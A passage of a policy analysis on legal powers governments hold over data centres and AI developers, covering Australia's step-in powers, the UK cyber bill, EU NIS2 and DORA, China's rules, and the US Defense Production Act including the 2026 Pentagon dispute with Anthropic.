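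Without a suitable statute, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to make cybersecurity checks binding for the water industry. In March 2023 it sent states a memorandum that interpreted its existing rules as requiring them to check cybersecurity during their periodic inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water industry associations, arguing that the agency had made a new rule without public comment and had gone beyond what Congress allowed. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, before the court ruled on the case.

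Unlike the TSA, the EPA had no clause that let it skip public comment in an emergency. It also had to oversee roughly 150,000 public water systems, many of them small and run by local governments, and it needed the states to inspect them. The TSA dealt directly with 100 large pipeline companies.

Cyberattacks have since hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, as Greig reported in October 2026 in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. The attacks have not given the EPA any new power. Congress has two competing bills, according to AMPYX CYBER's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*. One would give the EPA direct authority, and the other would give the job to an industry-led standards body.

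Binding oversight can also lapse. Congress let the law behind federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023, so CISA had to stop enforcing the rules.

### What a dormant statute for AI would contain

To work for AI developers as 49 U.S.C. 114(l) does for pipelines, a statute would have to make one agency responsible for the security of AI development, let the agency's head issue orders immediately on finding a danger, and provide for inspections and penalties. It would also have to cover training runs, model weights and releases, because authority over network security alone would let officials order a developer to improve its passwords but not block the release of a dangerous model.

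No American statute seems to contain all of this. CIRCIA will let CISA demand reports and enforce those demands with subpoenas, but not order a company to change anything. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, according to AMPYX CYBER's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate only companies with at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets in financial activities, which rules out the AI developers. A 1962 law lets bank regulators examine companies that do certain work for banks, such as bookkeeping. They might be able to examine a developer whose model did such work, but only for that service. The Defense Production Act comes closer, though officials have traditionally used its orders to speed up production.

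Listing the developers would be the easy part, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and reports under the 2023 executive order have already shown officials roughly who they are. The voluntary 30-day route of 2026 will keep officials' information current, much as the TSA's voluntary visits did for pipelines.

For AI, the shock is harder to predict. The public noticed Colonial's shutdown because drivers could not buy petrol. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's model weights, the developer's products would keep working, and the public might not hear about the theft for months.

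## Countries where designation brings binding orders

Australia has a statute, which works through designation, that comes close to an emergency law for data centres. American officials have no such law for AI. The United Kingdom, the European Union and China also attach legal duties to infrastructure status, though that status gives EU officials much less power than it gives Australian officials. Governments in all these places also screen foreign investment, and the British and Dutch governments used emergency powers on British Steel and the chipmaker Nexperia, but those powers do not depend on designation.

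### Which data centres Australia covers

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* at first covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Parliament extended it in 2021 to 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. Under the June 2026 text on the Federal Register of Legislation, a data centre or cloud service is critical if its provider knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to handle "business critical data" for a government body or for the operator of another critical asset. Such data include personal information on at least 20,000 people and information that an operator needs to run a critical asset. Operators of critical assets have to tell their providers about this use, so most providers should eventually know. The home affairs minister can also privately declare an asset critical, and the government keeps its register of critical assets secret.

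In Australia, companies must meet several duties as soon as an asset is designated. They must tell the government who owns and controls it, keep a risk management programme and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. The minister can also privately declare an asset a "system of national significance". The secretary of home affairs, the department's top civil servant, can then order the company to run cyber exercises, look for weaknesses and install software that sends system information to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency.

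Section 32 of the Act lets the minister order a company to do or stop doing something specific when there is a security risk. The minister must first negotiate in good faith, obtain an adverse security assessment of the company and find that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The company then normally gets 28 days to respond. This process suits a slow problem, such as an untrustworthy supplier with access to a control room, but it makes the power of little use during an attack.

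### How the Australian step-in power works

Part 3A of the Act, which Parliament added in 2021, is for incidents that cannot wait. The secretary applies for an authorisation, and the minister has to make the decision personally. The minister must be satisfied of four things:

- An incident has happened, is happening or is imminent.
- It has affected a critical asset, or is likely to.
- There is a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, its defence or national security.
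- No existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

If the incident is part of a declared national emergency, the minister can skip the finding about serious harm. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue a new one when it runs out. In urgent cases the minister can give an authorisation orally and write it down within 48 hours.

A flowchart from the Australian Department of Home Affairs sets out the three powers that an authorisation can grant. An information-gathering direction lets the secretary demand any information that may help officials decide whether to use their other powers. The demand must be proportionate and technically feasible. A company must answer even if the answer might incriminate it, although prosecutors generally cannot use the answer against it. The maximum fine for refusing is roughly A$250,000, which is very little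 for a large cloud company.

An action direction orders a company to do something or to stop doing something. The minister must approve the exact order, and can do so only after finding that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The order cannot require the company to attack the hackers in return. Breaching it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the accused took all reasonable steps to comply.

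Under an intervention request, ASD acts directly on the company's systems. The minister can authorise one only for a cyber incident, only if an action direction would not be enough, and only with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. The company normally gets 24 hours to comment on the draft. ASD staff may then read, copy, change or delete data, install programs, and disconnect or remove computers. If the company refuses entry, they can enter its premises anyway, and police may use reasonable force against property but not people. ASD must return any equipment it took once the response no longer requires it, and its head must report to ministers within three months.

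On the scale of control, these powers include information, direction and a brief, partial form of possession. ASD would control particular machines for particular purposes while the managers ran the rest of the company. If a covered data centre hosted a frontier model, the permitted acts would include copying or deleting the model weights, because they would be data on its computers. The act would still have to be a necessary and proportionate response to the incident. Disconnecting servers while a spy was copying the weights would probably pass that test easily, but ASD keeping a copy would be much harder to justify.

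### Court review and recorded use in Australia

A company has little chance of stopping an intervention in court. The 2021 amending Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) exempted Part 3A decisions from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal decisions and obtain written reasons for them. The constitution guarantees that the High Court can still hear a claim that the minister exceeded the power, but no tribunal can reconsider whether the decision was wise. ASD staff are also immune from lawsuits over anything they do under the power.

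The Australian law firm Lander & Rogers says the minister must follow prescriptive steps for an authorisation to be lawful, and expects the government to use the powers carefully. A company's best argument would therefore probably be that the minister missed a step, but ASD might already have finished its work by the time the company could make it. MetLife, by contrast, could challenge the reasoning behind its American designation.

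In 2022 hackers stole data on millions of customers from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, complained that the law had been useless in responding. Parliament amended it in November 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Systems that hold business critical data now count as part of the critical asset they serve, so a company can no longer argue that hackers who reached only its customer records did not reach its infrastructure. The government can now use information-gathering and action directions for any serious incident, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, but ASD can still intervene only in cyber incidents. The minister can also order a company to share personal information with another company, which would help banks protect customers after a data theft, but only if the minister responsible for privacy agrees.

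There seems to be no public record of Part 3A being used. Companies may cooperate because they know the power exists, as its supporters would expect, or the thresholds may be too high for ordinary attacks. The government has since consulted on changing the slower section 32 power. Thomson Geer, another Australian law firm, says the government wants "more flexible and targeted tools". Ministers apparently find the existing conditions too restrictive.

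### The British label and the bill behind it

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. At first the designation worked much as it does in the United States. Ministers promised a dedicated team of officials, priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre and better coordination with the emergency services, but companies took on no new legal duties.

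The duties are in the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which the government introduced in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. It would make data centres an essential service under the 2018 cybersecurity regulations. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as one megawatt of power for computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own business. A site for training frontier models would easily exceed both. Operators would have to register with the communications regulator, Ofcom, take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a first report and 72 hours for a full one.

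Clause 43 of the bill would let a minister order a regulated company to act against a threat to national security, and companies that disobeyed would face fines linked to their turnover. The government could keep an order secret on security grounds. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked in committee on 10 February whether some part of Parliament could examine even the redacted directions. The minister answered yes, but Spencer raised the matter again on a point of order at a later sitting. Australian law is clearer because it requires the secretary to report every Part 3A direction and request to a parliamentary committee on intelligence.

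The bill originally had little to do with AI models. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers in early September 2026 to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords had called for an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems.

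On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026) reads it more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their own models, and punish those that refuse. These powers would let officials gather information and give some directions, but would fall well short of a general power to switch models off.

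Smith objects that the government proposed all this at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, particularly because so much will depend on secondary legislation, which Parliament rarely amends or rejects. She also warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose access to them. As evidence, she cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no general AI statute, so its 7 percent must have had other causes, and the figure for the EU, which has one, is only four points higher.

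In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expected the bill to become law later in 2026 and explained that most of it will take effect only after further legislation and codes of practice.

### British financial regulators and their suppliers

British financial regulators already have a narrower power. Under a 2023 statute, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then demand information from the company, set rules for its services to financial firms, and order it to take or stop an action. As a last resort, they can ban it from supplying those firms. The rules took effect in January 2025. They fit cloud companies much better than the American category of financial market utility does.

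A year later the Treasury had not designated any company, so the regulators' powers did not yet apply to anyone. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on.

### European rules for networks, entities and cloud providers

The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, mostly applies without individual designation. It covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud computing and data centre services. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, and several were late. Companies must manage their security risks and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. National regulators can inspect them, issue binding instructions and fine the most important ones up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide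 turnover, whichever is higher. If a company still does not comply, regulators can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. NIS2 therefore lets regulators direct companies, but it does not give officials the power to work on a company's systems themselves.

A companion directive on the resilience of critical entities deals with floods, sabotage and other physical threats. It required member states to name their critical entities by July 2026. Those entities have to assess their risks, protect themselves and report disruptions, but the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of these duties because NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, already covers it. A data centre named as critical therefore gets most of its obligations from NIS2.

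The financial sector has its own law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, alongside data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began with registers in which banks and insurers record their technology contracts. They then judged how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers were, how far those customers relied on it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it.

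RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* notes that each designated company gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections, and fine a company that obstructs it up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. But it can only recommend changes to the company's security. A company that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and the overseer can make the refusal public. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their contracts with the company.

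Regulators can therefore directly compel Amazon or Google only to provide information. Any pressure to do more comes from the banks, which would have to stop using the companies if their own regulators told them to. That threat is awkward to use, since the authorities designated these companies because banks would struggle to replace them. Designation also gives the EU a legal entity within its jurisdiction, because banks may keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year of being designated.

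### Critical information infrastructure in China

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 created the category of critical information infrastructure, and the State Council issued detailed regulations that took effect in September 2021. The category includes networks and information systems in important industries, such as communications, energy, transport and finance, if their destruction or failure, or a data leak, could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest. Because this definition includes data leaks, it would cover the theft of model weights, whereas the American definition of 2001 covers only incapacity and destruction.

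Each industry's regulator writes its own criteria for critical infrastructure, identifies the operators and notifies them and the Ministry of Public Security. The government does not publish the resulting list. Operators have to set up a security department, vet people in key posts, test their systems at least once a year and report major incidents. If an operator merges or dissolves, it has to tell its regulator and deal with the infrastructure as the regulator requires. These duties give the state information about operators and some power to direct them.

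Operators of critical information infrastructure must also apply for and pass a security review if they buy network products or services that might affect national security. If an operator uses a product without the required review, regulators can fine it up to ten times the purchase price. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced that products from the American memory chip maker Micron had failed a review, and it told operators to stop buying them. Micron said that a tenth or more of its worldwide revenue was at risk. The CAC could do this without any authority over Micron because it could give orders to Micron's customers.

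Chinese officials can also influence companies that were never designated. Companies have to allow Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. State investors hold small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. In 2025 officials reportedly told large technology companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, without publishing an order. These other forms of influence make it hard to say how much the 2021 regulations add. The regulations probably matter most for routine security work, where officials need many companies to follow the same procedure, and for cases like Micron's, where Beijing wants to announce a formal legal reason.

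### A developer that owns no data centre

When a developer rents its data centres, laws that apply to buildings cover only the landlord. To cover the developer, a government needs a law based on the service the developer sells or the customers who depend on it.

In Australia the developer would probably fall outside the Act's main definition. The Act counts computer programs and data as assets, so a model alone could qualify in principle. But its provider would have to use it wholly or mainly to process business critical data for governments or critical operators, and a general-purpose chatbot has too many other users. A separate copy run in Sydney for a federal department might meet the test, but a model on servers in Texas would not, because the Act excludes almost all assets abroad. Part 3A is somewhat wider, because once an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can authorise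 directions about other assets in the same 11 sectors. If attackers used an AI service hosted in Australia against the power grid, the minister could perhaps order its provider to cut them off.

The British bill offers a more direct route, because it would let regulators designate critical suppliers. One condition, according to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*, is that losing the supply would probably do serious damage to the economy or disrupt everyday life. A developer whose model helped to run electricity networks might meet this condition, and Foot Anstey notes that the bill covers overseas companies that serve the UK. Smith argues that a developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company had built on its open-weight model, which anyone can download. This seems less likely, since the company would be running its own copy and the developer would have no continuing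 service to interrupt. If the Treasury designated a developer as a critical third party, the financial regulators could also give it orders, but only about its work for financial firms.

In the EU, a developer that sells access to its models online could arguably count as a cloud provider under NIS2, which covers software that customers use over the internet. NIS2 excludes data centres that a company runs only for itself, so a developer might gain no new duties by building a private training site in France. The British bill would cover such a site above ten megawatts. DORA could also apply, because it covers ongoing digital services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 19 companies designated under DORA in 2025, but the authorities update the list every year and will be able to see from the banks' registers how much work depends on each model. The EU controls models themselves through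 its AI Act, under which the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

China's 2021 regulations cover information systems as well as buildings, so the communications regulator can choose whether to treat a widely used AI service as critical. Even without that designation, developers have needed official clearance since August 2023 before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, regardless of who owns the servers.

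## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, whether or not the company has any special status. Australia's powers over data centres, by contrast, depend on designation. In February 2026 the defence secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

Congress passed the Act with seven titles in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. It renewed only three of them in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The other four expired, including powers to fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. The most important loss for state control was Title II, which let the government requisition private property. Since then, direction has been the highest level on the scale of control that the Act allows.

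### The three titles still in force

Title I gives the president two powers, over priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, the president can require "any person he finds to be capable" of filling a defence order to accept it and put it ahead of other work. Employment contracts are exempt, so the Act cannot make a researcher work for the government or stay at a company.

The allocations power lets the president divide up materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The Institute for Law & AI describes how officials might use Title I as a rough licensing system, either by allocating chips only to developers that met certain requirements or by giving other developers so much priority work that they had less capacity for dangerous models. The institute thinks this is unlikely, because it would be a far more aggressive use of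 Title I than any so far. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also formally find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in any other way without appreciable hardship to civilian buyers (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

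Title III lets the government pay for production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion. Officials have also used the Act to buy shares in companies. Some of the spending has little to do with weapons. By October 2026 the money was helping to pay for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Companies don't have to take the money, but those that do must accept its conditions, which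 could include reporting on their models.

Title VII contains the definitions and several powers, including the law on CFIUS. Section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying them out. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that President Trump used section 708 in June 2026 to seek agreements on munitions production. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause or slow the growth of their training runs together. Developers might otherwise avoid such cooperation for fear of antitrust enforcement.

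### What designation would add

A president can use Title I only to promote the "national defense". The definition, at 50 U.S.C. 4552, covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". An order for equipment to rebuild a power grid after a cyberattack therefore qualifies.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would add little to the president's power to issue priority orders, because the Act has its own definition of critical infrastructure. It covers physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that their "degradation or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health. The definition does not mention the 16 sectors, so a president could decide that a data centre meets it on the day he signs an order. A Pentagon order for an AI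 model would not need to rely on this definition, since military programmes already count as national defence.

Designation would give government lawyers a formal finding to cite. It could also strengthen a developer's case for federal loans and guarantees under Title III, which are open to a "provider of critical infrastructure". It would not change a company's grounds for refusing an order.

The meat industry shows that the critical infrastructure label does little without a priority order. In April 2020, when Covid-19 outbreaks were closing slaughterhouses, Trump signed an executive order under the Act to keep them open and described the closures as a threat to critical infrastructure. Families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, which argued that it had been acting under federal direction. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, finding that officials had encouraged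 the company to keep working but that its importance to the food supply did not make it an arm of the government.

### One rated order from start to finish

The Commerce Department runs the priorities system for most industrial goods under regulations at 15 CFR 700. The main tool is the rated order, which a supplier must fill ahead of its other customers' orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of them a year, and most attract no attention.

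Suppose the Army wants 200 generators from a manufacturer that has already promised its whole output to data centre builders. To take priority, the Army's order must carry a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that it is a rated order for national defence use. Most rated orders get the lower rating, DO, which puts them ahead of all unrated orders. The higher rating, DX, also puts an order ahead of DO orders, and the Pentagon reserves it for a few of the most urgent programmes, such as nuclear missiles.

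The manufacturer has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency the deadline can shrink to six hours. If the manufacturer cannot deliver on the Army's date, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may refuse the order altogether in a few cases:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
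- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private contractor that makes the item itself.

None of these applies to the generator maker, so it has to accept the order. It cannot charge the Army more than it charges other customers for a comparable order, but the Army gets no special discount. The company has to rearrange production only as far as the Army's date requires. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the engine maker has to put this work first too.

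A manager who wilfully ignores a rated order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, and the government would probably rely more on federal court injunctions. A company can ask the Commerce Department for a hardship exception, but it has to comply while it waits.

Section 707 protects a manufacturer from lawsuits if priority orders make it deliver data centre builders' generators late. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million that Eastern Air Lines had won against McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the protection applied even where officials had asked for military priority informally. The Supreme Court limited the protection's value in 1996, when it refused to make the government reimburse chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for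 it under the Act and paid to settle lawsuits by veterans. It held that section 707 gives companies immunity from claims but does not oblige the government to cover their costs. An AI developer that filled a military order and later settled a lawsuit over the results could also have to bear the cost itself.

Under the exemption for items that a supplier makes for its own use, an AI developer that kept a new model for internal research and had never sold access to it could apparently refuse a rated order for it. The developer would have to accept a rated order for a model it already sold. The Commerce Department can override this exemption and all the other optional grounds for refusal.

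### Ventilators, masks and the export rule

On 27 March 2020 Trump told the health department to use Title I to make General Motors produce ventilators. The company had never made them, but it had already announced that it would build them with Ventec, a small ventilator company. In April General Motors received a contract worth about $489 million for 30,000 machines. The order may have sped up the work, but it did not force an unwilling company into a new business.

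The Pentagon awarded $133 million under Title III for N95 face masks and $138 million for vaccine supplies, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Officials also put priority ratings on equipment and chemicals for vaccine development. In 2021 Congress added $10 billion for the Act's use in the pandemic.

The institute also writes that officials have not used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, but this seems to overlook a rule from April 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency cited the power when it barred companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. Because the rule kept scarce goods in the country, it would be a poor model for restricting a technology that officials thought dangerous. Still, it shows that officials can use Title I to hold goods back as well as to speed up production.

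### The reporting rule for AI developers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act to make AI developers report to the Commerce Department on their training, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above almost every model of the time. The department had sent demands for information by late January 2024, before publishing any rule. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

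Republican politicians and some industry groups questioned whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement. One objection was that the government was using a law about production to restrict an industry. The Institute for Law & AI finds this objection legally dubious, and it is a weak argument against a reporting requirement, since a company that files a report can go on training. The institute takes more seriously the objection that the requirement broke with past practice. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, including one of the AI sector in 1994, whereas developers now had to report on an "ongoing basis". When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush had objected even to the surveys, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on people who owned and worked in American businesses.

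Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. No court ruled on the reporting requirement. While section 705 remains in force, another president could issue a similar order without going to Congress.

### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, signed in the summer of 2025, ruled out using its Claude model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Act to force the company to cooperate, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the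 threat and turned to banning the company's products.

The Pentagon argues partly that it needs reliable suppliers. Commanders plan around the tools they have, and a supplier that decides during an operation that a use breaks its rules may take one away. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who think the ban was unlawful, accept that this is a real argument. The Pentagon also objects to a company deciding how the military may act. Congress, the courts and the president determine that, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, an AI developer should no more approve missions than an aircraft maker does. Voters can remove a president who misuses a lawful power, but they have no say over a company's usage restrictions.

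Anthropic replied that its two restrictions had not affected a single government mission. The Pentagon had known about them when it signed the contract. "Lawful" is a loose limit when the government can change its own policies and is often the first to interpret surveillance law. A day after the ban, OpenAI announced a contract for classified work and said it had red lines similar to Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use".

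The reliability argument is a better reason to change suppliers than to compel one. Compulsion hardly makes a company more dependable, and most buyers who dislike a seller's terms go elsewhere. The Pentagon would have a stronger case for compulsion if no rival could do the work. Hegseth's threat implied that Claude was irreplaceable, but within days Trump wrote that the government did not need it.

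### A model without its restrictions

A rated order to Anthropic could have been for the existing model under a contract without the two restrictions, or for a new version trained to carry out requests that Claude refuses. These two orders raise different legal problems.

If the Pentagon wanted only the contract changed, Anthropic could not easily claim that it did not supply the item. It would have to argue that its usage restrictions were among its regular terms of sale, which a buyer must meet. Government lawyers would probably answer that the phrase refers to ordinary commercial matters such as payment and delivery, and does not let a seller limit what the armed forces do with a purchase. The regulation also forbids suppliers to impose different terms on rated orders than on comparable unrated ones, but Anthropic could say that it treated the Pentagon much as it treated everyone else.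 No court has decided whether usage restrictions count as terms of sale.

Anthropic could argue that an order for a retrained model falls under the exemption for items a company does not supply, because a model without its refusals is a different product, which it has never sold and does not want to make. Title III would support this argument, since Congress created a separate power to pay for capacity that industry lacks, which would be less necessary if Title I let the government order a company to create it. The General Motors case is a weak precedent for the government because the company had volunteered. Agent Orange helps the government more, since the military prescribed the formula and the companies had to make it. But they were already selling its two ingredients, and the lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court was about who should pay, so the Court did not have to decide how far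 an order can change a product.

The government's strongest support is the statute itself, which applies to anyone the president "finds to be capable" of the work. A developer that has the weights, computers and staff is plainly capable of further training, which would cost far less than building a new model. The Commerce Department could also direct the company to accept the order despite the exemption. It is unsettled whether a department may use that clause to demand a new product and how closely a judge may examine the president's finding that a company is capable.

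Recent Supreme Court decisions might make judges cautious. In February 2026 the court held that the president could not use IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, to impose tariffs. In a part of the opinion that three justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts treated the lack of historical precedent for the power as a sign that Congress had not granted it. An order to retrain a model against its developer's wishes would have just as little precedent, but the government would be buying something for the armed forces, which is what Title I is for. An order to stop training would be much further from the Act's ordinary use.

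### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things they do not believe. A developer could argue that it uses training to choose what its model will output, much as an editor chooses what to publish, and that an order to train the model differently would force the company to express something against its will. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own expression.

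Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring it to write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple said that code is speech and that the order would force it to express a view it rejected. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the case before a judge ruled on that argument. The Defense Production Act would give the government a more specific legal basis than the old, general statute on court orders used against Apple.

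The government could rely on a 2006 decision about law schools that had to admit military recruiters or lose federal funding. The Supreme Court found that the rule mainly governed conduct and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Similarly, a military analyst who asked a retrained Claude to sort intelligence reports would be unlikely to take the answers as Anthropic's opinions. It is also unsettled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI said she was not prepared to hold that it was at that stage of the case.

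No court has ruled on whether an order under the Act to train an AI model would be compelled speech. The argument that it would be is strongest against an order to retrain the model, because the company's staff would have to write new training material and choose new behaviour. It would be much weaker against an order to drop two clauses from a contract. A judge might never reach the question, since courts usually avoid constitutional questions when they can settle a case on the wording of a statute.

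### The report about Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as leverage over the board of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. The board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. The report relied on three people familiar with the matter (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). A defence official told Cook that the discussions "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies had proposed any such thing. Trump said he had contacted the board himself and "convinced them" to bring Huang back.

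The Act does not allow a president to choose a company's managers, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. An unnamed official told the *Post* that the Act could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which would have reduced the company's potential profits. If the report is right, officials considered threatening Nvidia with a lawful kind of order to get Huang reinstated, which they had no power to demand.

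The rules on rated orders would have limited such a threat. The Pentagon has to buy what it orders, at roughly the price other customers pay, so the number of chips it could divert would depend on its budget. Nvidia might also have challenged the order as a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation was not the real reason. Still, a board that wanted good relations with the government, or feared for its export licences, might have given in before a court could hear the case.

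### An expiry date in December

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and in December a defence law extended them to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) that moves the expiry to 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026). Government funding runs out on the same day. At the end of November, Congress had not agreed on a full budget or another stopgap, although senators expected a short extension (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

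In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would allow priority orders only during a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under that rule, Hegseth could have carried out his February threat only during a declared emergency. This might not have been much of an obstacle, because dozens of declared emergencies are usually in force and the Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill does not mention a requirement that orders relate to the emergency. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also stop a president from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

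If Congress lets the Act lapse again, four sections will remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026): the limits on wage and price controls, the immunity for companies that obey orders, the rules on voluntary agreements, and the law on CFIUS. Developers could therefore still agree, with the president's approval, to slow down together, but the government could not use section 705 to demand their safety tests. Military orders would probably continue in some form. When the Act lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H.W. Bush issued an executive order in January 1991 that based priority orders for the armed forces on other statutes, including the law on military conscription.

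## Foreign-investment review, golden shares and government stakes

Foreign-investment review would continue even if Congress let most of the Defense Production Act expire. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can set conditions that govern an American company for years after a deal closes. Since 2025 the US government has also taken stakes in companies that had no foreign deal for the committee to review.

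### How a CFIUS review works

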